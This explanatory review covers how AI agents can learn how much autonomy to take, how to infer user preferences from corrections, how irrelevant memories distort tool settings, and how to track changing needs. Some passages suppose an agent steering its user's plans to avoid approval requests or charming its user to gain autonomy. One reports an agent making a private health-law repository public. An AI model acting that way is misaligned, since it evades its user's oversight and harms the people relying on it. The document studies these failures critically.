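A very strict starting profile may prevent the agent from reaching the best level of autonomy, while a very loose one lets an untested agent act alone. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits where failure would have serious consequences and looser ones elsewhere.

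### The convergence theorem

The main theoretical result is that a system using gated exploration will eventually become level-optimal, whatever it assumed about the person at the start. This depends on four conditions:

- The person is consistent, so two identical requests nearly always get the same answer.
- The probabilities of the person's responses are stationary, meaning that they stay fixed over time.
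- Every combination of situation and action keeps coming up.
- A path of neighbouring levels, all acceptable to the person, leads from the starting level to the best one.

With enough feedback, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones. One more response then has almost no chance of changing which level of autonomy looks best, so the system has identified the level it should use. Exploration always has some chance of moving the system to a neighbouring level, so it eventually reaches that level.

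An agent that gains autonomy one level at a time can get stuck if the user rejects an intermediate level. For example, a user might be happy for a software assistant to reorder coffee unsupervised but unwilling to watch it fill a basket. If the assistant must work under supervision before it can act unsupervised, it will keep asking that user to approve coffee orders forever. Designers of software assistants may do better to leave the supervised level out.

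### The simulated robot and car

The theorem doesn't give any idea of how long convergence takes, so Basich and colleagues ran simulations. In one, a robot delivers parcels on a campus with road crossings and coloured doors. The colours mean different things in different buildings, and the robot has to learn from feedback which doors it may open. At crossings and doors it starts with only manual control and prior approval, and everywhere else it may act alone. When the robot repeated one fixed delivery, its actions were divided among the levels as follows:

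| Level | Run 0 | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Prior approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

At run 25 the robot acted alone much less than at the start, and half of its actions needed someone watching. By run 150 it had stopped asking for approval and did seven-eighths of its actions alone. A user who gave up on it at run 25 would have seen mostly the burden of training it.

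The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to learn the right level of autonomy for almost all the states it could still reach. When each delivery was random, it needed about 375 signals and 450 runs, but it learned the right level for nearly the whole campus. An assistant that gets five responses a day would take 55 days to collect 275. It would probably need more responses than that, because an inbox and a dozen shops contain many more kinds of situation than a campus map.

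These are simulations in which a program that follows fixed rules stands in for the person. They show how fast the system learns when the theorem's conditions roughly hold, but not whether real people meet those conditions. Basich and colleagues also did preliminary work testing an early version on a working self-driving prototype. They mainly report that it is hard to specify the model well enough for real roads.

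The 2022 article varied how consistent the simulated driver was as a car drove random routes around Amherst, Massachusetts. Three drivers gave correct feedback 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, and a fourth started at 60% and improved with each trip. The car became level-optimal in every reachable state with all four, but the 80% driver had to give roughly twice as many responses as the others.

The car also changed its routes to avoid the town centre and the university, where it would have needed more help. That saves a driver some work, but similar behaviour in an assistant could be unwelcome. For example, an assistant might need approval to book restaurants but not to arrange video calls. If its objective penalises asking for approval, it may start suggesting video calls to its user's friends, unless the objective also accounts for what the user loses by not having dinner with them.

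### A limit that depends on the person's opinion

This definition of competence measures what the person will accept rather than what the agent can do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". A driver who underrates the car will permanently keep it at a low level of autonomy.

One argument for this definition is that the agent can respect a limit without knowing the reason for it. A delivery robot's sensors may miss black ice on a pavement, but the robot will stay in if the person refuses to let it out alone in January. Designers also don't have to choose an arbitrary pass mark for competence.

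This guards well against excessive caution but doesn't help with overconfidence. Suppose a user approves every purchase because they wrongly believe that the assistant checks each shop's returns policy. The system will conclude that it is competent to buy things alone. Approval from a user who has stopped reading the requests has the same effect. Basich and colleagues assume that the person understands the agent well enough to stop it from doing things it can't do. They suggest an initial training period and standard criteria for feedback to make that more likely.

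*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) takes the opposite approach. The machine judges its own competence, based on what it knows about the world and itself and on how well it can reason about a task and carry it out. Self-assessment can reveal a weakness that the user doesn't know about, but its accuracy depends on how well calibrated the machine is. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, it seems sensible to require both the user's permission and a good measured success rate before an assistant acts alone.

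### When the theorem's conditions fail

Stationarity is the hardest condition to defend over six months. Basich and colleagues accept that people will change their responses as they watch the system work, but expect those responses to settle as long as the system's abilities stay fixed. The simulated driver who improved with each trip gives this some support, but was moving towards a fixed set of right answers. A real user's wishes can change, and so can the assistant's abilities if the provider replaces the language model. In the 2022 version, the system also stops exploring once further feedback seems to have no value, and it then has no built-in reason to ask again.

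Responses vary between people too. In preliminary data from the self-driving prototype, two safety drivers overrode the car in noticeably different circumstances. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model suits everyone. A provider therefore shouldn't give a new user's assistant the permissions that earlier users granted to theirs.

Even if nothing changes, some situations are too rare for an agent to learn from. In the fixed-delivery simulation, the robot never learned the right level for about 10% of states, because it visited them too rarely or not at all. A system can generalise from similar situations, but that is risky where mistakes are serious. In the 2020 driving simulation, Basich and colleagues deliberately stopped the car from generalising across distances, so approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not count as evidence about a vehicle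 at any other distance. Over six months, an assistant may deal with only one funeral, one tax deadline and one hospital admission. Two hundred approved grocery orders are no evidence that it may decline invitations for a user whose father has just died. In cases like these, the assistant may have only its starting profile to rely on, which is a good reason to make that profile strict.

A consistent person can also look inconsistent to an agent whose model lacks a relevant feature, such as whether a door opens by pushing or pulling. The system still converges, but possibly to a low level of autonomy. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to search for such missing features.

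### Adaptive and fixed autonomy compared

There is less evidence on whether people work better with an agent that changes its autonomy. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested this with 50 people in a computer game set in an office. The study used an older kind of agent than today's language-model agents, one that followed hand-written rules and did not learn.

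Each participant sorted books and filed documents with a simulated robot for three rounds of eight minutes. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the robot could fetch their labels. A different ten people worked with the robot at each of four fixed levels of autonomy, from none to high. For another ten, the robot changed its level with the situation. For example, it fetched a label without being told to if it was confident about the colour, and otherwise asked the person.

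The adaptive robot's teams had the highest average score, 220 points, against 211 with high autonomy and between 197 and 206 with the rest. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the paper's conclusion that adaptive teams performed best may hold only for this sample. The adaptive teams did accept significantly more deliveries than those with no, low or moderate autonomy, but so did the teams with high autonomy. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer adaptation to a high fixed level. That may be because mistakes did little damage in this game. When the robot brought the wrong label, people usually found a use for it or asked for another, and lost only a few seconds.

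Participants with the low-autonomy robot reacted to only 27% of its 2,181 messages asking what to do. Some said they had missed messages because they were busy with their own part of the task. This is a problem for competence-aware systems, because Basich and colleagues assume that every approval request gets an answer. A real assistant would need both their method and a plan for unanswered requests, like the one in Electric Elves.

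Other researchers adjust autonomy to the person's trust. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) estimates trust from the sequence and timing of the commands that people and robots exchange in a search-and-rescue task. It defines autonomy as the probability that a robot will not follow an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning. In a user study, this method improved task performance and people's acceptance of the robots compared with a method that ignored trust. But the robots also try to build and repair trust, and more trust doesn't make a robot more reliable, so a personal assistant shouldn't be able to gain autonomy by charming its user.

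### When to withdraw autonomy

Gated exploration only adds permissions. A competence-aware system can still choose a lower level if refusals or overrides count heavily enough against the higher one, but in the 2020 model unsupervised action produces no feedback, so once the assistant buys groceries alone, it can't learn from the user's responses that its choices have become worse. The 2022 version allows overrides at the unsupervised level, but its navigation experiment sets their probability to zero.

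One remedy is to keep checking a sample of the assistant's actions. Suppose an update raises the share of bad purchases from 1% to 20%, and the assistant makes five purchases a day and shows the user a random tenth of them. Even if the user recognizes every bad purchase they are shown, catching the first one will take ten days on average, and the assistant will have made about ten by then. If it showed the user every purchase, they would catch the first bad one in about a day. A sample of one in ten may be enough for groceries but not for train tickets.

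Changing an agent is a reason to reduce its autonomy, even if nothing has gone wrong. Basich (2020), in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, suggests that after a modification the system could return to a lower level of autonomy in every affected state and earn back the higher level. He notes that it is hard to predict which states a change will affect, and that discarding all the old feedback is wasteful. A new calendar connection probably affects only calendar work, but a new language model could affect everything, and a full reset might then require another few hundred responses from the user. A reasonable compromise is to reset autonomy for actions that could do serious harm and check the others more often for a few weeks.

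The length of a good record also matters. If an assistant stops asking about groceries after thirty approvals in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, even if the user checked all thirty carefully. It takes about 300 successes without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These figures assume that the next action resembles the earlier ones, so a long record of £20 purchases is weak evidence about a £2,000 one.

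How an assistant's autonomy should change after a mistake depends partly on how likely it already was that the assistant had developed a fault. Suppose a purchase goes wrong 1% of the time normally and 20% of the time if there is a fault. If the chance of a fault was 2% beforehand, one bad purchase raises it to about 29%, which might justify closer checking. If the provider replaced the language model yesterday and the chance of a fault was already 20%, the same bad purchase raises it to about 83%, and the assistant should go back to asking before it buys. When a mistake would be very harmful or impossible to undo, a much lower probability of a fault is enough to justify withdrawing autonomy.

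How much autonomy the user should withdraw after a mistake depends on its cause. If the assistant ordered the wrong size of shoes, the user might only want to go back to approving clothing purchases. If it bought something because a stranger's email told it to, the same weakness could affect how it handles messages and the calendar, so all of its permissions need review.

It also matters when in a task an agent loses autonomy. In the 2020 driving simulation, the car needs approval before it pulls out around an obstacle. Once it is in the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop and wait for approval, so the driver has to supervise or take over. Similarly, if an assistant cancels its user's old flight and then loses permission to book the new one, stopping would leave the user without a flight. It should either finish the booking under supervision or tell the user at once that they need to complete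 it themselves.

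## How does an agent work out which features of a situation matter?

An assistant with permission to book dinner on its own still has to choose a restaurant. Restaurants differ in price, noise, distance, menu and hundreds of other features, and its user cares about only a few of them. The assistant can go wrong here in four ways:

- It knows that a feature matters but not what its value is. The user hates noisy restaurants, and the assistant can't tell how loud the new Thai place gets on a Friday.
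- It knows the value but not how much the feature matters. The restaurant is 25 minutes away on foot, and the user has never mentioned walking.
- It relies on an irrelevant feature, one that the user's wishes don't depend on, because that feature accompanied their past choices. The user has eaten Italian food at every family dinner because their sister picks the restaurant, so the assistant starts booking Italian restaurants for clients.
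- It lacks a feature that it needs. One friend uses a wheelchair, so the user turns down restaurants with steps at the entrance, but the assistant's model has no entry for steps.

An agent that is uncertain about a value is missing a fact about the world, which it can often find with a phone call or a web search. The other three problems are harder, because an agent can have all its facts right and still choose badly.

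### Learning weights from corrections

Most of the research on this problem comes from robotics, where the usual model treats what a person wants as a weighted sum of features:

reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each Φ measures how much of a feature a plan contains, and each θ is the weight the person gives to that feature. The robot knows the features, but only the person knows the weights.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) applied the model to a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table next to a seated person. If the arm carries the cup too high, the person can push it down. A conventional arm gives way to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Their arm instead treats the push as evidence that its weights are wrong.

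It first estimates the path that the person would have preferred, by bending its planned path smoothly around the point of the push. Then it compares the features of the two paths and shifts each weight by the difference:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. The rule assumes that people tend to make corrections that score well by their own weights and take little effort. The robot therefore chooses new weights to maximize the corrected path's score minus the planned path's score, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the change from the old weights. This shifts the weights in proportion to the difference in features between the two paths.

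Because the robot learns weights and not just a new path, the correction also affects the rest of the task. After someone pushes the cup closer to one table, the arm will also carry it lower over a second table.

Ten people tried both kinds of arm on three household tasks. With the learning arm they used less force and spent less time correcting it, and the cup stayed closer to the path the experimenters had asked for. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, the learning arm scored 5.1 and the conventional one 1.7. But people didn't find the learning arm more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". This is a small example of the tension between adapting to a person and staying predictable to them.

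### Lessons that nobody meant to teach

A correction usually changes more than the person intended. Someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it by accident, and the agent's update rule can't distinguish the intended change from the accidental one.

The same thing can happen to the six-month assistant. Suppose, in an invented example where α is 0.5, that it scores restaurants on quietness and closeness, each from 0 to 1. The user's real weights are 0.45 for quietness and 0.6 for closeness. The assistant has the right weight for closeness but gives quietness only 0.2.

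| Restaurant | Quietness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The assistant books A, and the user changes the booking to B because A is too loud. B scores 0.5 higher on quietness, so the weight on quietness correctly rises from 0.2 to 0.45. But B is also further away and scores 0.3 lower on closeness, so the weight on closeness falls from 0.6 to 0.45, although the user never meant to say anything about distance.

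The next week the choice is between C and D. With its new weights the assistant picks C, by 0.56 to 0.54. The user prefers D, by 0.65 to 0.62, and changes the booking again. This second correction raises the weight of closeness to about 0.63, but it also cuts the weight of quietness to 0.25. If the assistant now chooses between A and B, it will pick A, the restaurant the user rejected at the start.

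Bajcsy and others proposed a remedy in a 2018 conference paper, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, which forms part of the longer article by Losey and colleagues. The robot assumes that each correction is about a single feature and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the restaurant example, the first correction changed quietness more than closeness, so the assistant updates only the weight on quietness. Its weights then match the user's exactly, and it books D without help.

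In simulations, updating one weight at a time instead of all at once made no difference when the simulated person corrected the arm perfectly. It helped when the person was clumsy and tended to pull the cup towards themselves while pushing it down. The clumsy person had to intervene at 3.6 points in the task on average, compared with 5.2 when the robot updated all the weights at once.

The results with real people were less clear-cut. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high and, in a second task, also held it at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the robot learned better weights if it updated one feature's weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, updating this way made the robot less likely to spoil the cup's angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height significantly less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the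 wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what it had learned, but they didn't spend less time or force correcting it.

These results are decent evidence for fewer accidental lessons but little evidence for less work. Eleven of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and all had seen the desired path beforehand and knew which rule the robot was using. A user choosing a restaurant often has no such target in mind.

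The rule can also pick the wrong feature. If the only quiet restaurant with a free table is across town, distance may change more than noise, and the assistant will conclude that its user prefers distant restaurants. The full method compares the correction with the changes expected from a shift in each weight. If quiet restaurants tend to be far away, a switch to a quiet, distant one would still count as evidence about quietness. Losey and colleagues use the largest change as a shortcut because the full comparison is too slow while the arm is moving. An assistant can take a few extra seconds to book a restaurant, so it wouldn't need the shortcut.

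Words can also resolve much of the ambiguity. QuickLAP, a 2026 system by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, combines physical corrections with speech. A language model infers from the person's words which features matter and in which direction, and the system uses this to interpret the physical correction. Adding words is easy with a software assistant, since a user who swaps A for B can add "somewhere we can hear each other". Interpreting related corrections together can also help. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) treats several corrections as connected evidence about one objective, where earlier methods interpreted each one separately.

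All of these methods depend on assumptions about why people correct an agent. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a study with 60 participants, lists three common ones: people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from theirs, they can predict accurately whether a correction is necessary, and they trade precision against physical effort. The first looks doubtful for a personal assistant. A user may move dinner because a friend's train is late, which has nothing to do with their taste in restaurants. They may also accept ten mediocre bookings because changing them is too much trouble.

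Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback can concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help. "Don't book that place" could express any of these, and only a general preference should change the weights the agent gives to features.

### Caution when a weight is unknown

An instruction can leave completely open how much a feature of a situation matters. Suppose a user says in January "always book the cheapest flight", when all their flights are short daytime hops. In April they need to get to Lisbon. The cheapest flight costs £180 and includes a night in an airport, while a direct flight costs £260. Taken literally, the instruction means booking the £180 flight, but the user wasn't thinking about nights in airports when they gave it.

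Inverse reward design treats an instruction as evidence about what someone wants rather than as the goal itself. A designer states an objective with certain situations in view, and the robot assumes that this objective leads to roughly the right behaviour in those situations (summarised in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*). Many sets of feature weights fit that assumption, so the robot keeps a probability distribution over them. The January instruction is strong evidence that the user cares about price, but almost no evidence about overnight stops, because none of the flights had one.

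The agent can then plan cautiously by choosing the option with the least bad worst case across all plausible weights. If avoiding a night in an airport might be worth anything from nothing to £300 to the user, the £180 flight could effectively cost £480. The direct flight costs £260 whatever the weight, so the cautious assistant books it. Bobu and colleagues also describe a method for physical corrections in which the robot optimises for features whose weights it is confident about and avoids those it is unsure of.

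Whether caution saves money depends on how much the user could lose. Suppose a flight with an overnight stop costs £180 and one without costs £260. If there is a 10% chance that avoiding the stop is worth £300 to the user, and otherwise they don't mind it, the cheap flight has an expected cost of £210. A cautious assistant that books the £260 flight then wastes £50 on average. If there is instead a 10% chance that the stop would make the user miss a wedding, at a loss of £2,000, the expected cost of the cheap flight is £380, and caution saves £120 on average.

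The larger problem is that almost every situation contains something new, such as an unfamiliar airline, airport or booking site. An agent that treats each new feature as potentially disastrous will only repeat what it has done before. It makes more sense for the agent to plan for the worst case only when a loss could be large or permanent, and to ask the person about the rest. "Would you spend a night in Madrid airport to save £80?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the agent may be able to use the answer for several later bookings over six months. The simple thresholds for asking leave out this future benefit, so a long-running agent should ask somewhat more in its early weeks than they suggest.

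Being cautious about weights also doesn't help an agent account for a feature missing from its model. If an assistant's model includes quietness, price and distance but not steps, it can't be careful about steps, however uncertain it is about the weights of the other three.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

An agent may still be able to tell that something is missing, because the person's choices stop making sense. Bobu and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Their model of a person has a parameter β, and the probability that the person makes a particular choice is proportional to

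e^(−β × cost of the choice)

The person chooses at random when β is zero, and always chooses the best option by their own weights when β is very large. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β along with the weights and use it to measure how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing.

A test of the idea used a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The three features in the robot's model were efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table led the robot to the right weights with a high β. A person's slightly shaky demonstration of the same movement also led to the right weights, with a somewhat lower β. The last demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which the model had no feature for. The robot spread its belief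 almost evenly over all the possible weights, at the lowest values of β, because no weighting of its three features explained the demonstration.

A small version for the assistant uses invented numbers, with scores in place of costs. The assistant thinks its user cares about either quietness or closeness, and gives each a 50% probability. One evening there are three restaurants to choose from. One is quiet, one is close, and one is neither but has no steps. The assistant starts by assigning a 50% probability that its model explains the user's choice well (β = 3) and a 50% probability that it doesn't explain the choice at all (β = 0).

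If the user picks the quiet restaurant, the probability that quietness is what matters rises from 50% to 77%. Suppose the user instead picks the restaurant without steps. That choice had a probability of only 4.5% under a working model, whichever feature mattered, but 33% under a useless one. The probability that the model works therefore drops from 50% to 12%, and to about 2% after a second such choice. The assistant's belief about quietness and closeness does not change.

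That last result is the main benefit, because an ordinary learner would have attributed the choice to one of the features it had and concluded that its user likes noise. When β is close to zero, every set of weights explains the choice equally badly, so the agent learns nothing about the weights from it. At intermediate values of β, the agent learns a little.

What an agent should do with a correction it can't explain depends on the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying something with a person should stop and ask. One that works near a person and gets only occasional corrections might discard the correction. That seems a poor choice for a personal assistant, because the user took the trouble to make the correction and will have to repeat it later.

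Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a basic weakness: a model can often explain a choice tolerably well for the wrong reason, and it will then treat a missing feature as a little noise. If a person picks a restaurant because it has no steps, and it also happens to be quiet, the assistant will attribute the choice to quietness with no drop in confidence. This problem gets worse as the model gets richer, and only more varied evidence can correct it. Their experiments involved robot movements with a handful of features. Low confidence may be a much weaker warning sign in a language model, which can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice.

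### Adding the feature

Once an agent knows that its model is missing a feature, it has to find out which one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person to teach the feature separately. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well to one side of it. From a few such movements, the robot learns a measure of distance from the laptop, adds it to its model and then works out how much weight to give it. In tests with a real arm and with people in a simulated environment, this took less data than learning the whole reward from scratch with a neural network, and the learned reward carried over better to new situations.

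A user can teach a software assistant in a similar way, by ranking five restaurants from easiest to hardest to enter, but it is usually simpler to say "check that there are no steps". The assistant then has the feature to check, but it often has to phone to find out whether a restaurant has steps, because many don't mention them on their websites.

The person may not be able to name the missing feature, or may not realise that the agent lacks it. For example, a competence-aware robot, like those of Basich and colleagues, might be unable to tell push doors from pull doors. It asks for approval before it pushes any door, and the person approves only at push doors. If the robot's model records only the building and colour of each door, these answers look random. The robot will then keep asking at every door, or leave doors to the person, for as long as it runs.

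*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* uses a person's feedback to find features missing from the robot's model. As a made-up example, suppose a robot has collected 20 approvals and 20 refusals for pushing doors. If it sorts them by door colour, each group has as many approvals as refusals, so colour doesn't explain the person's answers. If it sorts them by whether the door has a pull handle, the group with handles has 19 refusals and 1 approval, and the group without has 19 approvals and 1 refusal. The robot should therefore add the handle to its model. It can then push doors without handles on its own, if the person agrees.

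But a search like this can easily pick out an irrelevant feature. With two approvals and two refusals, a feature that varies at random has a one in eight chance of separating them perfectly. If the robot tries 20 such features, the chance that at least one fits is 93%. With twelve responses instead of four, it falls to about 1%. Electric Elves cancelled the meeting with a division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. An assistant that works with someone for six months will often have only three or four examples of anything unusual.

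Even a long record can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If a user has flown with one airline forty times, always to the same city, they may like the airline, or they may have a client in that city and no other direct flight. These explanations can lead to different choices once the user travels somewhere else. The assistant should then compare airlines or ask, rather than count each of the forty bookings as separate evidence that the user prefers that airline.

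### Irrelevant memories in language-model agents

Agents built on language models seldom keep an explicit list of features and weights. Many store notes about the user in persistent memory and give them to the model with each request, leaving the model to determine how much each note matters. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the preferences in such notes into behavioural ones, such as tone and personality traits, which are often stable across tasks, and topical ones, such as a liking for a certain kind of film, which vary more with the context. A stable trait can still be irrelevant to a task, so an agent should not apply it everywhere just because it is stable.

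In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's memory of a user has no bearing on the task. Agents act through tools, which are software with settings that the model fills in. In one scenario, the user skims novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The tool offers a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check of the data, and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose the quick one.

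The MEMDRIFT benchmark has 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each agent handled the same request five times with no memories, five times with five or six neutral memories, and five times with five or six memories that expressed one trait. The trait was impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. Fixed rules were then used to count how many of the important settings had changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. The degradation rate is the average share of these settings that got worse, so if a task has four and an average of two get worse, the rate is 0.5. Subtracting the rate for neutral memories from the rate for trait memories leaves the part due to the trait.

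The rates for eight models ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories of a trait. The effect, which Dabas and colleagues call "tool-drift", can appear on the first call rather than building up gradually. Even a small share of trait memories among neutral ones could produce nearly the full effect. When the models could reply in conversation, they rarely asked for clarification before going ahead.

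These rates don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. A language model wrote the scenarios and repeatedly revised them to make GPT-5.2, the target model, go wrong as much as possible. People then checked that the scenarios were realistic and the memories irrelevant. Most of the other models did worse than GPT-5.2, so the weakness isn't unique to it. The memories also tended to share words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories of the same trait from a different scenario, the effect fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4, though the effect for GPT-5.4 was still well above the neutral rate.

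The problem also persisted with three widely used memory systems, which decide what to store and when to retrieve it. These systems often dropped the context when they saved a note. "Skims novels on the train" might become "prefers speed", and the model then cannot recover the fact that the note was about novels.

Real tools also have this kind of vulnerable setting. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10% of them. Dabas and colleagues tried to produce the effect in copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a private code repository public, although the repository held software covered by health-privacy law.

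To find out why this happens, the researchers looked inside one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it chose a setting. They first recorded how its internal activity changed when they told it to be, for example, thrifty in all its decisions. Irrelevant memories of thrift pushed the activity in the same direction as that instruction. When the researchers pushed the activity back, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. This is good evidence that the shift causes the mistakes, at least in this model. The model's attention also moved toward the memories and away from the request and the tool's description. Shared words explain part of the effect, but replacing them with synonyms reduced it only from 0.33 to 0.24.

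### Why telling the model to ignore them isn't enough

Instructing the model to judge whether each memory is relevant and ignore those that aren't only partly helps. The instruction cut GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33. The rate with neutral memories was 0.07, so about 60% of the excess degradation remained. This may be because the model treats a memory much like an instruction, so the added instruction competes with the memory without removing it.

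A separate filter can remove irrelevant memories before they reach the model. Dabas and colleagues tested one from OP-Bench (Hu et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots bring up personal details where they don't belong. The filter removed every harmful memory in MEMDRIFT, but this was an easy test because MEMDRIFT's scenarios keep personal life and professional work strictly apart.

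Real memories are harder to filter. A note that the user follows Peter Singer's ethics looks irrelevant to planning a meal, unless one knows that it probably makes them a vegetarian. Dabas and colleagues built 50 such cases from PersistBench, another 2026 benchmark, by Pulipaka and others, which tests whether a language model disregards its long-term memories when it should. On these cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. An assistant with this filter might judge better when to book a quiet restaurant, but fail to consider that the friend uses a wheelchair.

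They suspect the cause is training, which rewards models for personal touches and rarely penalises them for misplaced ones. They suggest training on examples like those in MEMDRIFT but didn't test this. Better judgment of relevance would still not solve the problem of memories that were once relevant but are now out of date, or of memories that an attacker has planted.

An assistant can avoid some of the damage by storing the context of a choice along with the choice itself. "Chose the cheapest trainers in March, for the gym" is longer than "prefers cheap options", but much harder to misapply to a medical appointment. The comparison behind MEMDRIFT could also serve as a check during normal use. Before an action with serious consequences, the assistant could prepare the tool call twice, once with its memories and once without, and show the user any important setting that differs. This would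 help because few users will ever look at a tool's settings, whereas in a chat they can see when a misplaced memory has affected the answer. Some of the differences will be good personalisation, such as an aisle seat for someone who always wants one, and the user can approve those once for all similar bookings. The check requires a second call to the model, and it works only if the assistant's builders have marked which settings are important.

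## How can an agent keep up with a person whose needs change?

A memory can be relevant to a task and still be out of date. Suppose the six-month assistant has learned by February that its user is happy to take meetings before nine o'clock. In March the user declines one. There are four broad explanations:

- The refusal is noise. The user disliked the agenda or pressed the wrong button, and nothing has changed.
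- It is a temporary exception. The user has flu and will accept early meetings again in a few weeks.
- The user's preference has changed for good, because they now want to spend their mornings writing.
- The user's ability has changed. They would still like to attend but can no longer drive, and the first bus arrives at half past nine.

Each explanation calls for a different response. The assistant should ignore noise, pause early meetings during an illness, and replace a stored preference when the user's preference has changed for good. If the user can't get to the meetings, it should offer a taxi or a video call rather than drop meetings they still want.

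### How many refusals make a change?

Bayes' rule shows how far each refusal should move the assistant towards the view that something has changed. Suppose that the user accepts early meetings with probability 0.9 under the old preference and 0.2 under a new one. Before any refusal, the chance that the preference has changed is 5%. These figures are invented. A refusal then has a probability of 0.1 under the old preference and 0.8 under the new one, so

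P(change, given one refusal) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

The later steps are easier to follow as odds. The odds of a change start at 1 to 19. Each refusal multiplies them by 8 (0.8/0.1), and each acceptance divides them by 4.5 (0.9/0.2).

| What the user does | Probability that the preference has changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| Refuses once | 30% |
| Refuses twice | 77% |
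| Refuses three times | 96% |
| Refuses twice, then accepts | 43% |

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of how likely it is that the preference has changed. If that chance is already 30% because the user has just mentioned a new baby, a single refusal raises it to 77%. If it is 1% because people rarely change the preference, two refusals raise it to only 39%. The calculation also treats each refusal as separate evidence, but three refusals on one morning after a bad night's sleep should count as little more than one.

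The user might instead have a temporary illness, during which they also refuse 80% of early meetings. If the starting probabilities are 5% for an illness, 5% for a lasting change and 90% for neither, then illness and lasting change each rise to about 49% after three refusals and 50% after ten. More refusals rule out noise, but they can't show whether the cause is an illness or a lasting change, because both predict refusals equally well.

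When a person declines three early meetings, the assistant may not know whether they dislike early meetings or have a temporary reason. Either way, it should stop accepting early meetings for tomorrow. The difference matters when the assistant books an eight o'clock class that starts in two months, or writes a note to its memory. The note "Declined three early meetings between 3 and 14 March, reason unknown" is true in both cases, while "Dislikes early meetings" has about an even chance of being wrong.

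Waiting can help the assistant tell the two explanations apart, because most illnesses end. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an illness would be over a month later. If the user accepts an early meeting then, the probability of a lasting change falls to 19%, and if they refuse, it rises to 82%. But the assistant gets this evidence only if it offers another early meeting. If it has stopped offering them, it won't find out if its note is wrong. It should try again after a while, or ask "Are early meetings out for now, or for good?" The user can answer in a few seconds without saying that they are ill.

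### Forgetting too fast and too slowly

A simpler method, with no explicit probability of change, is to give recent responses more weight than old ones:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest response

The latest response counts as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, and w sets how quickly older responses lose influence. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 and the assistant stops accepting early meetings when the estimate falls below 0.5.

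With w at 0.5, a single refusal takes the estimate to 0.45. A user whose preference hasn't changed still refuses one early meeting in ten, so the assistant will repeatedly abandon a correct preference. With w at 0.05, a chance refusal has little effect, but after a real change the estimate takes about 17 early meetings to fall below 0.5. At two a week, that is two months of unwanted meetings. With w at 0.2, three refusals in a row bring the estimate below 0.5, which is close to the number the Bayesian calculation gives for these figures.

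No single value of w suits everything an assistant knows. A taste in films may fade within weeks, but a peanut allergy doesn't become less likely because nobody has mentioned it for months. When the user moves house, the assistant should replace the old address at once, because two addresses can't be usefully averaged.

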